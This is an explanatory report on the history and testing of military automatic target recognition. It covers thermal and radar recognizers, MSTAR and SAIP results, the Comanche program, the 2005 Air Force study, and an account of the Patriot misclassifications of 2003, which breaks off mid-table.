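*Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (Becker, Weiss and Hübner, 2026) describes a way to predict a person detector's performance from one unlabeled image. The researchers, at the German research organization Fraunhofer, applied 17 kinds of artificial damage, including blur, noise and pixelation, to labeled everyday photographs and recorded how the detector performed at every threshold. They then trained a small second network to predict the detector's precision and detection probability from its internal signals on a single image. On new photographs, the predicted curves relating the two measures were off by 0.054 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.128 for a prediction that ignored the image.

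The best threshold was about 0.27 for undamaged photographs and about 0.05 for pixelated ones, so an operator who kept the original setting would have missed many people whose scores had dropped. Choosing the threshold separately for each image produced a modest gain, raising a combined score for precision and detection probability from 0.641 to 0.660. The study did not test new viewing angles or military vehicles.

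The self-aware detection method from the same institute only gives a warning. It measures how far a detector's internal signals for an image are from their average for undamaged images, so it does not depend on the detector's confidence. It would probably not flag a sharp picture of a Marine under a box, because the picture is undamaged. Methods that look for unfamiliar content may flag clean images of new scenes and miss blurred images of familiar ones.

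Many label-free methods rely only on the outputs of the model under test, which become less trustworthy as conditions change. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) therefore adds guidance from a foundation model, a large general-purpose model trained on broad data. This helps only if the two models make different mistakes. Zang and colleagues note that two detectors trained on the same data may give the same wrong answer, in which case comparing them would not reveal the error. A foundation model trained on few near-vertical pictures of missiles might also be a poor guide.

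Analysts can check a random sample by hand without assuming anything about what has changed. If they check 100 randomly chosen reports, they can estimate precision to within about 10 percentage points. To estimate detection probability, they would have to search a random set of whole images themselves.

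## Thermal-image target recognizers from the 1980s to the 2010s

Thermal cameras record the heat that objects give off, so soldiers can use them at night. A vehicle that has been running often shows up as a bright patch on darker ground, and by the early 1980s engineers were building recognizers to search for such patches. *Aided and Automatic Target Recognition Based Upon Sensory Inputs* (Ratches, Walters and colleagues, 1997), a review of ten years of this work by Army scientists, reports that the US Army's laboratories evaluated more than 75 target recognizers between the early 1980s and the mid-1990s. One of those laboratories scored rival programs on the same scenes for more than a decade, so its results are unusually easy to compare.

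### From a warm patch to a label

Ratches and colleagues describe the recognizers of the early 1980s as a chain of four steps: detection, segmentation, feature calculation and classification.

Detection compares the brightness of a patch with that of the ground around it:

contrast = (target brightness − background brightness) / background brightness

Suppose a tank that has just been driven has a brightness of 130 and the ground has a brightness of 100. The contrast is 0.3, and software with a threshold of 0.2 reports the tank. After a cold night with the engine off, the tank's brightness might be 90, for a contrast of −0.1. A program that detects only hot patches misses it. A program that also accepts cold patches, with a threshold low enough to catch this tank, will report many puddles and patches of shade. At some point as it cools, the tank is exactly as bright as the ground, and its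 contrast is zero.

Segmentation separates the object from its background. A filter marks the places where brightness changes sharply, and the software joins them into a closed outline and counts every pixel inside as part of the object. Because the outline follows differences in heat, it may enclose only the engine if the engine is hot and the rest of the hull is as warm as the ground. It can also take in a warm rock touching the tank, and a tree trunk in front can split the tank's outline in two. Army tests showed that methods based on outlines were sensitive to image noise, viewing angle, differences between vehicles and partial cover.

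The software then reduces the outline to a few numbers, called features, such as the length of its perimeter or the ratio of its height to its length. A tank seen from the side, with a hull 7 meters long, a height of 3.3 meters and a gun that extends 2.4 meters past the front, has a height-to-length ratio of 3.3 / 9.4, or 0.35. If the crew turns the turret so that the gun points at the camera, the ratio becomes 3.3 / 7, or 0.47. If the gun points forward but a bush hides the front 3 meters of the outline, the ratio is 0.52, close to the 0.51 of an armored personnel carrier 4.9 meters long and 2.5 meters high.

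The classifier compares these numbers with those of the training vehicles. One common method finds the closest stored examples and assigns the most frequent label among them. If every tank in the training set had its gun forward, the tank with the turned turret and the tank behind the bush would both be labeled personnel carriers. Real recognizers used several features, but they calculated all of them from the same outline, so one bad outline could make them all wrong. The programs also ran in one direction, so the classifier's results could not be used to correct the outline. Ratches and colleagues blame the weak results mainly on the features, which designers had chosen by intuition without analyzing how heat forms an image.

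In the late 1980s engineers began to replace outlines with template matching. The software finds any patch of about the right size that stands out from its surroundings, then compares it with stored pictures of each vehicle, adjusted for viewing angle and distance. It labels the patch as the vehicle in the closest picture, or rejects it as a false alarm if the match is poor. The method depends on knowing the object's distance. Without a laser rangefinder, the software usually estimates the distance by assuming, for example, that the ground is flat, as Ratches (2011) notes in *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks*. If it puts a vehicle at 2 kilometers when the true range is 2.5, its templates will be 25 percent too large.

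### Scores from a painted landscape

The Army's night vision laboratory at Fort Belvoir, Virginia, tested recognizers on a model landscape at a scale of 400 to 1. Staff hand-painted the vehicles, rocks and trees in shades that imitated hot and cold surfaces, filmed them with a television camera and inverted black and white in the picture. This let them test programs built years apart on the same scenes. Ratches and colleagues say that the model was meant for comparing programs, not for measuring absolute performance. They also report experiments in which a recognizer's scores on the model and on real thermal images were statistically identical. Those experiments used the same targets, ranges and thermal conditions in both sets, so they show that the model reproduced those scenes well but are not evidence about other scenes.

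Even in low clutter, meaning scenes with few background objects that resemble targets, the early programs detected at most 70 percent of vehicles. They did little better than guessing at classifying vehicles as tanks, personnel carriers or trucks. The testers left clutter out of the 1984 and 1986 trials because the programs raised so many false alarms. The template matchers they tested from 1988 detected about 80 percent of vehicles in low to medium clutter but still raised frequent false alarms. Since the later programs faced harder scenes, the scores probably understate the progress.

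Walters, a co-author of the review, also gave people and a range of recognizers the same images, which had fairly benign backgrounds. The table gives each group's average, with the lowest and highest results in parentheses. The last two rows count only vehicles that the person or program had already detected.

| Measure | Recognizers | Human observers |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles detected | 69% (60–87%) | 68% (52–83%) |
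| False alarms per square degree | 8.2 (3.5–13.3) | 0.23 (0.02–0.9) |
| Right label out of three | 71% (54–73%) | 66% (34–80%) |
| Right label out of eight | 29% (27–35%) | 59% (30–81%) |

A square degree is a patch of the view one degree wide and one degree high. Testers use it for ground-level cameras because their view runs from a few meters away to the horizon, which makes counts per square kilometer awkward.

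The programs raised about 35 times as many false alarms as the observers did, and with eight types to choose from they labeled vehicles correctly half as often. A tank crew might therefore have disagreed with a vendor who used the first and third rows to claim that software matched people. The programs labeled the M60 tank correctly 17 percent of the time and mistook it for an M163, an anti-aircraft gun on a personnel carrier's chassis, 19 percent of the time. The observers labeled it correctly 77 percent of the time. When the averages for detection and labeling are combined, the programs found and correctly named about 20 percent of all the vehicles, and the observers about 40 percent.

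The laboratory also measured how detection depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the difference in brightness between target and background divided by the camera's random noise. The curve of detection rate against this ratio bent at about 5 for eight recognizers that worked in quite different ways. Below that point, detection fell steeply for the recognizers with the fewest false alarms. If the camera's noise is 5 units, a tank 30 units brighter than the ground has a ratio of 6, which drops to 3 when the tank cools to 15 units above the ground. Ratches and colleagues had no theory to explain why the bend was in the same place for all eight.

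Clutter lowered the best detection rate of one modern template matcher by up to 40 percent. In heavy clutter, the matcher did worse at the highest and lowest image resolutions than at those in between, because its estimate of the boundary between the vehicle and the background became less certain.

### New scenes and new image collections

According to Ratches and colleagues, the early recognizers performed significantly worse on targets or in conditions outside their training set. They do not give figures for the drop and had no good way to predict it. Nobody had found a usable measure of clutter, so trained observers sorted scenes into low, medium and high by eye. The difficulty of a scene also depends on the target. In thermal images of the American desert, cacti look like people, so clutter is high for software that searches for soldiers and very low for software that searches for vehicles.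 Buyers could therefore learn little from a recognizer's score on one collection of images about how well it would do on another.

Computer-generated scenes might have filled the gaps in the collections, but Ratches reports that in the Army's trials, recognizers had much different false alarm rates on generated images than on real ones, though they detected about the same share of targets in both. He suspects that the generated backgrounds contained different target-like objects. A developer relying on such images could have predicted the detection rate in the field but badly misjudged the number of false alarms.

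Adding a second sensor helped more. The Army flew a thermal camera with a laser scanner and a radar that measured the distance to each point in the picture. On desert images, combining heat with distance cut false alarms nearly tenfold at the same detection rate. On images of farmland and woods, combining the thermal camera with radar also cut false alarms significantly but improved detection only somewhat. These results support the view that many false alarms came from objects that looked like vehicles in thermal images alone. Ratches and colleagues warn against concluding from these trials that the second sensor had eliminated false alarms, and they kept further details in the classified literature.

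### The 2011 verdict

Fourteen years after the first review, Ratches judged the performance of existing recognizers "largely deficient compared to the requirements". He gave two main reasons. Targets are hard to find in realistic surroundings, and universities, which might have supplied new ideas, could not get the classified images needed to develop them.

The laboratory results support his first reason. Aided recognition, in which a person checks the software's reports, was useful in low clutter, but medium and heavy clutter caused an unacceptable number of false alarms. Camouflage, decoys and changes to the vehicles lowered performance further. Software did somewhat better with images taken from aircraft than with images taken from the ground, partly because targets stand out more from the background when seen from above and partly because the aircraft's known altitude makes distance easier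 to estimate. In ground combat, Ratches writes, false alarms can be so frequent that the operator turns the software off. They can also be dangerous, because a crew that fires at a false target reveals its position.

The second reason, secrecy, is a weaker explanation. Thermal images of foreign tanks and the specifications of military cameras were classified, so universities with foreign students often could not use them. Researchers instead developed programs on civilian cars on American highways, and their results were of little use for predicting performance in battle. But Ratches also says that the military's own laboratories collected the classified images easily and extensively. Secrecy may have kept out better methods, but it cannot explain why the methods of the Army and its contractors, who had the data, failed in clutter. By 2011 the Defense Department had released an unclassified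 collection of more than 300 gigabytes, with military vehicles, civilian vehicles and people, though it covered only one kind of scenario.

Secrecy also makes the verdict hard to check. Ratches writes that he cannot give precise figures for the current state of the art in an unclassified article, and he does not publish the requirements either. Readers therefore cannot measure the gap between performance and requirements that he calls a deficiency, and have to rely on his judgment as an engineer whose colleagues ran the tests.

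### The Comanche's target detector

The Army planned to use this technology mainly in the RAH-66 Comanche, a stealthy scout and attack helicopter, until the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan shifted attention to surveillance. The helicopter's software would automatically scan the battlefield and identify and rank targets, according to GlobalSecurity.org's profile, *RAH-66 Comanche*. The crew could then spend less time exposed to enemy fire while searching.

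Development of the Comanche helicopter began in 1983. GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in *Comanche Helicopter* that the targeting detection system still posed technical risks by 1992. In September 1993 the Army told the contractor to postpone work on the target detection and classification software for a year, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Acquisition Management of the RAH-66 Comanche* (2003).

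In 1999 the Army's Comanche helicopter program ran a series of tests that it had to pass before entering full development, including one that measured the range at which the thermal sensor allowed recognition at night. *Comanche (RAH-66)*, an entry in that year's report by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), described these as developmental tests that were not run under operational conditions. It added that the program had not yet had a dedicated operational test and that none was due until 2004. Two years later the Army had proven the thermal sensor on a Black Hawk helicopter but not on the Comanche, according to GAO's *Comanche Program Objectives Need to Be Revised to More Achievable Levels* (2001). The head of the test office doubted that anyone could predict whether the Comanche's subsystems would work in an operational environment.

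By October 2002 the Army had spent 6.0 billion dollars on research and development, and the Pentagon had just approved the program's fifth restructuring. The new schedule moved the start of operational testing from August 2004 to April 2006. Aided recognition that combined several sensors had cut false alarms in the Army's earlier trials, but the new schedule left it to the third and last production version.

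The Pentagon test office published its clearest statement about the software in 2003, in an entry also titled *Comanche (RAH-66)*. The office wrote that the detection and classification software was "outstanding" in the laboratory in known terrain, but that its performance could degrade in surroundings with complex patterns of heat and shape. The entry gives no percentages, false alarm rates or numbers of images. The Army canceled the helicopter in February 2004, before any operational test of the software.

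Comanche was cancelled after good trials, before it produced any field results. The published record shows that the software did worse on difficult scenes than on easy ones, which testers had already found in the laboratory. It does not show that the software performed worse in the field than its tests had suggested, and the software does not appear to have caused the cancellation. Warrior Maven's *RAH-66 Comanche* lists the reasons as the cost of the purchase (roughly 40 percent of the Army's annual aviation budget), the helicopter's vulnerability to air defenses, radar-equipped Apaches already entering service, and drones that could scout without risking a crew.

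### Tuning to the test and unrealistic requirements

Tuning recognizers on the same images used to score them, a common explanation for disappointing performance, was probably not the main problem with the early thermal programs. It should have produced high official scores and low later results, but the official scores were already poor. The Army's procedure, as Ratches describes it, also scored programs on images not used for training.

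A milder version of the explanation is harder to dismiss, since even unseen test images can closely resemble the training images. The Army used its model landscape from the early 1980s, and a company returning with an improved program could have learned which kinds of scene to expect. Ratches attributes the technology's maturity to years of "constant test-fix-test cycles" for particular missions, which suit software to those missions but prepare it poorly for others. He also says government evaluators and developers regularly argued over whether the training images represented the test images. A developer could fairly object to a test on a vehicle missing from the training set, and an evaluator could fairly reply that an enemy will not limit itself to vehicles in the set.

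A program's scores on its training images, on unseen images from the same collection and on a new collection would show why it does worse on new images. Suppose it finds 90 percent of vehicles in the training images, 60 percent in the unseen images and 55 percent in the new collection. Most of the loss then comes from fitting the training images too closely. If the scores are 90, 88 and 55 percent, the program learned the first collection well, and the new one differs from it. Neither Army review publishes such a set of scores. The Comanche's good results in "known terrain" fit the second pattern, but they would also fit a program that found cluttered scenes harder, however familiar they were.

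The opposite explanation is that reasonable software was held to unreasonable requirements. Ratches and colleagues expected recognizers to be much faster than people but not more accurate, and the observers in Walters's test detected 68 percent of the vehicles and named 59 percent of those correctly. Software was unlikely to reach the required 90 percent on such images when trained people fell so far short of it. The demands also grew. During the Cold War the Army mostly wanted to find and recognize tanks, but by 2011 it also wanted to know whether a person in a city street intended to attack. Ratches thought fully automatic recognition might be unattainable, though he cites evidence that software can help a person find targets about ten times faster.

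This argument is stronger for identification and for missiles that choose their own targets than for false alarms. The observers looked at the same pictures as the software and raised about one thirty-fifth as many false alarms, so the pictures contained enough information to reject most of the rocks and trees that the programs reported. An operator could also find the software inadequate and turn it off without holding it to an ambitious specification.

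## Radar-image recognizers and the tests that changed the conditions

A thermal recognizer can lose a tank that has cooled to the temperature of the ground. Radar supplies its own illumination, so it works at night, through cloud or smoke, and on vehicles with cold engines. In the early 1990s DARPA funded radar recognizers as part of Warbreaker, a program to find and destroy mobile targets such as Scud missile launchers. Developers and outside testers later scored radar recognizers on vehicles that differed from the training examples. The results show which differences affected performance, something the Army's thermal reviews could rarely do.

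### How a radar image shows a vehicle

A synthetic aperture radar sends out pulses as its aircraft flies along and combines the echoes from the whole stretch of flight, as if it had one very long antenna. The resulting image looks like a photograph, but the brightness of each spot depends on how much of the pulse came back. A flat armor plate reflects the pulse away from the radar, like a mirror, unless it faces the radar squarely. A corner where three surfaces meet sends the pulse straight back. A vehicle therefore appears as a cluster of bright points with a dark shadow behind it. *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP* (Novak, Owirka and colleagues, 1997) includes an image of an Army truck in which the brightest spot is the corner between the floor and two walls of the cargo bed. If the truck turns a little, that corner may stop reflecting toward the radar while another part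 becomes bright, although a photograph would hardly change.

### The three-stage pipeline

MIT's Lincoln Laboratory developed the design that later radar recognizers followed. *Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System* (Novak, Owirka and Netishen, 1993) describes its three stages, each of which examines fewer places in more detail than the one before.

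The prescreener looks for spots that are bright for their surroundings. It compares each spot with a frame of 80 cells around it, leaving a gap so that the frame does not include parts of the same vehicle:

score = (brightness of the spot − average brightness of the frame) / standard deviation of the frame

Suppose a spot has a brightness of 50 and its surroundings average 20. In a smooth field with a standard deviation of 5, the score is 6. At the edge of a wood with a standard deviation of 15, it is 2. A threshold of 3.5, which the laboratory used in a later version, would detect a vehicle in the field but miss an equally bright one by the trees. The formula should keep the false alarm rate constant over different ground, but only if brightness follows a bell curve, and in sharp radar images it usually does not.

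The discriminator takes a square of ground 120 feet wide around each candidate and tries to reject trees and other natural objects. It slides and rotates a vehicle-sized rectangle to the position that encloses the most reflected energy, then calculates three features. One is how much the brightness varies inside the rectangle, and another is the share of the energy that comes from the brightest 5 percent of pixels. Both tend to be higher for vehicles. The remaining feature, called fractal dimension, measures how tightly the 50 brightest pixels cluster. The software counts how many boxes of two by two pixels it needs to cover them:

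fractal dimension = log₂(50 / number of boxes)

The bright pixels of one tree were so scattered that covering them took 41 boxes, which gave a feature value of 0.29. The bright pixels of a house roof lay in lines and patches that needed only 21 boxes, which gave a value of 1.25. Because the feature separates natural objects from man-made ones, roofs and bridges usually pass this stage.

The classifier uses template matching, like the later thermal programs. It stores 72 images of each of three vehicles (a tank, an armored personnel carrier and a howitzer), one for every 5 degrees of rotation. It rejects a candidate as clutter if its best match scores below 0.7.

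The table gives the share of vehicles remaining after each stage. The last two columns cover the same camouflaged vehicles. The radar could send and receive waves that vibrate horizontally or vertically. The laboratory compared images that combined three of these send-and-receive channels with images from one.

| After this stage | False alarms per km² | Uncamouflaged vehicles | Camouflaged, three channels | Camouflaged, one channel |
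|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescreener | 30 | 100% | 82% | 65% |
| Discriminator | 3 | 100% | 75% | 57% |
| Classifier | 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 24% |

The system found 100 percent of the 177 uncamouflaged examples, but the engineers had trained it on those examples and set its thresholds to find them all. The fair test was on the 162 examples under radar camouflage, where it found 70 percent. It identified the type correctly in 85 percent of those, or about 60 percent of all 162. The false alarm rate was measured over only 5 square kilometers of ground, so the final figure of 0.3 rests on one or two false alarms.

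Every image also came from the same radar at the same downward angle. Novak and colleagues expected problems under other conditions, because a vehicle's appearance changes with its rotation and with the radar's downward and forward or backward angles. Covering five downward angles, five forward or backward angles and eight turret positions would raise the number of stored images from 72 to 14,400 per vehicle. In the same issue of the Lincoln Laboratory Journal, Verbout, Irving and Hanes reported that a template classifier of this kind did surprisingly badly on some vehicle types because the new image and the best stored one had different viewing geometries. They proposed calculating the stored images from three-dimensional information about each vehicle instead.

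### MSTAR and the vehicles that did not match

Researchers in DARPA's Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition (MSTAR) program distinguished standard conditions, in which test vehicles closely resemble the training vehicles, from extended operating conditions. The extended conditions include different radar angles, vehicle variants, turned turrets and partial cover. The program's images became a common test for radar classifiers, and a public set of them is still in use.

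In the fall of 1995 a radar imaged 18 vehicles from all sides at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama. The images were single-channel, the kind on which the 1993 pipeline had done much worse. Novak and colleagues used ten of the vehicles to build stored images and tested the software on the other eight. Six of those were further examples of three stored types, the Soviet BMP-2 and T-72 and the American M2. The other two, a Humvee and an M35 truck, were of no stored type, so the right answer was "unknown". The team repeated the test at several levels of detail. "Sharpened" in the table means that extra processing brought one-meter images to roughly half-meter detail.

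| Smallest detail in the image | All answers correct | T-72 without side skirts | T-72 with fuel drums | Humvee rejected as unknown | M35 truck rejected as unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 93.9% | 98% | 85% | 77% | 98% |
| 0.5 m | 84.1% | 96% | 85% | 25% | 95% |
| 1.0 m | 45.4% | 51% | 37% | 9% | 69% |
| 1.0 m, sharpened | 73.4% | 84% | 75% | 38% | 90% |

The two T-72 columns come closest to comparing mild and harder conditions with everything else held constant. The stored T-72 had side skirts and no drums on the back. In the sharpest images, removing the skirts made almost no difference, while adding drums lowered recognition by about 13 percentage points. The software labeled nearly all of the missed images "unknown", which is a safer error than naming the wrong vehicle. It made the more dangerous error with the Humvee, which it identified as an M113 armored personnel carrier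 in 145 of 244 images at one-meter resolution.

All of these images came from one radar at one site, with the vehicles standing in the open. According to *Effects of Polarization and Resolution on the Performance* (Novak, Halversen and colleagues, 1995), organizations at the time typically tested their own algorithms on a single set of images from a single radar, which made it hard to compare one program's results with another's.

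### From the laboratory to the image analyst

DARPA meant to use this classifier in a project called Semi-Automated IMINT (image intelligence) Processing, or SAIP. *An Architecture for Semi-Automated Radar Image Exploitation* (Sisterson, Delaney and colleagues, 1998) describes a system that combines detection and recognition software with human analysts. The software marked candidates, and the analysts decided what each one was.

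The project was meant to make up for a shortage of people. Seven analysts and a supervisor typically needed about half an hour to report on the missile launchers, tanks and trucks in a set of images. According to Novak and colleagues, two analysts and a supervisor could do it within five minutes with SAIP. This is a developer's claim, and the article reports no trial with analysts to support it. It does report a test of the software alone, on 1,528 vehicle images and 30 square kilometers of countryside. The prescreener kept 95 percent of the vehicles and 905 false objects. After the discriminator, 90 percent of the vehicles and 30 false objects remained. After the classifier, about 80 percent of the vehicles and 3 false objects remained, or 0.1 false objects per square kilometer.

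The developers had in mind images from the Global Hawk drone, which would be able to cover 140,000 square kilometers a day at one-meter resolution. At 0.1 false alarms per square kilometer, that would mean 14,000 false alarms a day, or about one every six seconds. The test left out SAIP's other filters, which would have removed some of these. They included terrain maps, comparison with earlier images and a check for vehicles in military formations. But the vehicles and the countryside came from separate images, so the test also left out vehicles beside tree lines, which the prescreener is likely to miss.

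### The Air Force study of 2005

Eight years later, the Air Force asked its outside scientific advisers how close automatic recognition was. Their *Report on Automatic Target Recognition* (Air Force Scientific Advisory Board, 2005) concentrated on software that helps analysts find vehicles in radar images, and concluded that no "silver bullet" would dramatically improve performance in the near term. The panel was not hostile to the technology, since its chairman worked for Raytheon, a large defense contractor, and it recommended continued investment.

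False alarms were the main obstacle. The board estimated that, for images with one-meter detail from a single pass, they were up to 100 times too frequent to screen everything that one Global Hawk could collect. An appendix to the study shows why, with a simple model. An aircraft that searches C square kilometers an hour, raises F false alarms per square kilometer and stops for T hours to check each one really covers:

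search rate = C / (1 + C × F × T)

A second aircraft could do the checking instead. False alarms would be 1/√F kilometers apart on average, and a new one would appear every 1/(C × F) hours, so the second aircraft would have to fly at C × √F kilometers an hour to keep up. The table applies both formulas to a search rate of 4,000 square kilometers an hour and a one-minute check, values the board used in its own examples.

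| False alarms per km² | Area one aircraft covers per hour | Speed a second aircraft would need |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 km² | 4,000 km/h |
| 0.1 | 522 km² | 1,265 km/h |
| 0.01 | 2,400 km² | 400 km/h |
| 0.001 | 3,750 km² | 126 km/h |

The model favors the software by assuming that the check never makes a mistake and that real targets are too few to add any work. Even so, at the rate of 0.1 measured in the SAIP test, the aircraft would cover about an eighth of the ground its radar could see.

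The board also published results from outside evaluators, who had run several developers' programs on images the developers had never seen. The images showed detail down to 0.3 meters and included 12 types of target and 15 other vehicles, with three downward viewing angles, several backgrounds, partial cover, vehicle variants, open hatches and turned turrets. The programs gave consistent results under these extended operating conditions.

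| Setting | Vehicles detected | False alarms per km² from the landscape | Right type | Other vehicles labeled as targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More detections | 90% | 1 | 85% | 50% |
| Fewer false alarms | 50% | 0.02 | 95% | 10% |

Lincoln Laboratory's 1993 result of 70 percent at 0.3 false alarms per square kilometer lies between these two rows, so the developers' figures for finding vehicles in a landscape held up fairly well, but their figures for rejecting other vehicles did not. In the 1997 test, at the same level of detail, the classifier had accepted 12 percent of the images of the Humvee and the truck. Outside evaluators found acceptance rates of 50 percent at the high-detection setting, and 90 percent when they counted only vehicles about the size of a target. Because the programs and vehicles differed, the comparison cannot show how much one program got worse, but it does show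 that a test with two unfamiliar vehicles reveals little about a road full of them. The board warned that most development and testing failed to explore the problem at all, although a recognizer with this weakness will label civilian and allied vehicles as targets.

One case in the study comes close to a measured drop in performance between testing and use. A program collected a library of target images at great expense while developing its recognizer, then changed the sensor before production. The recognizer did worse on the new sensor with the old library. The cause is unusually clear because the sensor changed between the two results. The board did not name the program or give the size of the drop, but it complained that programs did not always set aside money to update their libraries.

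### Why analysts made little use of the tools

The board found that in 2005 commanders were still asking Global Hawk for only a small fraction of the images it could collect, because nobody could have looked at the rest. They preferred daylight pictures, then thermal ones. They used radar only when neither was possible, and then for close-up images of chosen spots. This left little work for a recognizer, which was meant to search wide areas of radar imagery. The commanders' choices made sense, because people identify vehicles more easily in sharp photographs, and the software was not good enough to make the wide radar images worth collecting.

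Analysts also resisted the tools. The board blamed this partly on crude displays that "often substitute one type of confusion for another". It expected that software marking likely targets would raise an analyst's output without reducing the workload. The board based these judgments on nine days of briefings by laboratories, companies and military users and measured none of them, but they fit the test results. An analyst who finds that half the trucks the software marks are ordinary ones has good reason to go back to searching by eye.

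Recognizers did better in narrow jobs. The board's few examples of success include the radar on the Apache Longbow helicopter, whose recognizer took more than ten years to develop, and the system that lets Tomahawk cruise missiles correct their course by comparing the ground below with stored pictures. The board also thought that steering a weapon in the last part of its flight was well within reach, because by then somebody has chosen the target and the software has little ground left to search.

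### What a high MSTAR score can hide

Neural networks have since replaced stored templates in most research, but the three-stage design is still used. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces that design to the Lincoln Laboratory papers of 1993 and shows how later networks incorporated older ideas, including the prescreener's comparison of a spot with its surroundings.

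In an MSTAR image of a square 120 feet wide, a tank takes up about 25 square meters, or roughly 2 percent, and the rest is ground. The 1993 discriminator measured brightness only inside a vehicle-sized rectangle, but a network that receives the whole picture can use anything in it. Each vehicle at Redstone Arsenal had its own place in the array. If a test uses the same parked vehicle, imaged at a downward angle of 17 degrees for training and 15 degrees for testing, the same patch of grass appears in both sets. A network could then score well by recognizing the grass, just as a network could tell launchers from trucks by the concrete under them.

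Researchers can check whether a network relies on the background by blanking out the vehicle. With ten vehicle types, a network that is only guessing should then be right about 10 percent of the time. If it is right 60 percent of the time, it is using the ground around the vehicle. Testing on a different vehicle of the same type also helps, because that vehicle stood on a different patch of grass. Scores on the second and third T-72s in Novak and colleagues' 1997 test are therefore better evidence that the software recognized the tank than a score on the training vehicle from a slightly different angle would be. Only images from another site and another radar would show whether the software also depends on features of the original site or radar.

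The field has been slow to move to such tests. Zhou and colleagues note that a 2016 survey, which proposed a way to score whole recognition systems, relied mainly on settings like those of MSTAR rather than cluttered cities or scenes with several targets. They say a useful system must handle, among other things, unfamiliar target types, other radars, turned turrets, partial cover and jamming, a list that overlaps heavily with the extended operating conditions of the 1990s. They still describe use in real operations as challenging and call for larger image collections and fairer tests.

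## How Patriot classified friendly aircraft as missiles in 2003

Patriot, the US Army's main ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, labels objects mostly by how they move, whereas Lincoln Laboratory's radar recognizers labeled vehicles by how they looked in an image. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft that the system had labeled as missiles, killing three airmen. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to it.

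Patriot classified objects using rules, not machine learning. Its computer checked each object against criteria that engineers had written for each kind of threat. The AI Incident Database's *Patriot Missile System Misclassified US Navy Aircraft* nonetheless calls Patriot an AI system, and Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* treats the shootdowns as a precedent for mistakes by military AI.

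The shootdowns still count as recognition failures. Patriot used hand-written rules, as many early thermal recognizers did, and it did a similar job of turning sensor measurements into a category that soldiers then acted on. Such rules can fit field conditions as poorly as the patterns a neural network learns, though an investigator can read them and see which ones an aircraft met. The same mistake happened in December 2024, when the US Navy cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a friendly F/A-18 after identifying it as an anti-ship cruise missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

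### From radar track to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control station on a truck, where two soldiers sit side by side at radar screens. Riggs, a Dallas television reporter who traveled with a Patriot battalion, described the station in *Blue On Blue* (2004). A battalion's command post coordinates its batteries and connects them with other forces.

Patriot's radar measures an object's position repeatedly, and the computer combines the measurements into a track, a record of the object's height, speed and direction. Patriot can handle between 90 and 125 tracks at a time, according to Army figures reported by the news agency UPI (2003).

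The battery can then question the object by radio, using identification friend or foe (IFF). The ground station sends a coded signal, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft answers. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used Mode 1, an unencrypted code, and Mode 4, an encrypted one. A correct answer is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is only weak evidence that the object is hostile, because a friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken. The battery may also receive identifications from its battalion or from radar aircraft, and crews know which flight corridors friendly aircraft should use.

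The computer also compares the track with stored criteria for different types of threat. A ballistic missile follows an arc that lets the computer calculate where it came from and where it will land. An anti-radiation missile homes in on radar emissions, so it flies toward the radar. If the track meets the criteria for one of these types, the crew's screen shows the matching symbol.

Once Patriot has classified a target, its response depends on its operating mode, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who has worked on air defense systems for more than 35 years. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorizes it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. A launcher on standby cannot fire in either mode, but once somebody returns it to ready status, a battery in automatic mode can engage without further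 command.

The interceptor flies toward a predicted meeting point while the radar sends it corrections. The newer PAC-3 interceptor switches on its own seeker near the end of its flight and destroys its target by hitting it. Operators can order an interceptor to destroy itself in flight.

The label also determines which firing rules apply. Patriot's job in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles, and batteries could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense. Phil Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, asked after the war why the batteries were targeting aircraft at all. The investigations suggest that once the system had labeled an aircraft as a missile, the crew applied the rules for missiles, so Patriot's lack of a role against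 aircraft no longer protected the pilot.

### The Tornado

Royal Air Force Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23 (still March 22 in Britain), a Patriot missile hit it at 17,938 feet. The pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams, died instantly. Their names appear in the Ministry of Defence's *Flight Lieutenant Kevin Barry Main and Flight Lieutenant David Rhys Williams killed*.

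The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry that had access to the wreckage, the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses. The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming directly at the battery. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defense.

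Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile when the aircraft began its descent. According to a 2004 press report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the pilot started down from 23,000 feet, so the aircraft had lost about 5,000 feet when the missile hit it. The Board found that the descent matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Those criteria were very broad because engineers had based them on the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide.

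The Ministry did not publish the criteria, but a hypothetical example can show how broad criteria cause this mistake. In this example, the computer labels a track as an anti-radiation missile when it meets four conditions. The table compares a rule that covers every anti-radiation missile in the world with one that covers only the types the enemy is known to own.

| Measurement | Worldwide rule | Rule for this enemy | Jet coming in to land |
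|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 200–1,200 m/s | 600–1,000 m/s | 250 m/s |
| Angle of descent | over 2° | over 20° | 5° |
| Direction of flight | within 10° of the radar | within 10° of the radar | 6° off |
| IFF reply | none | none | none |

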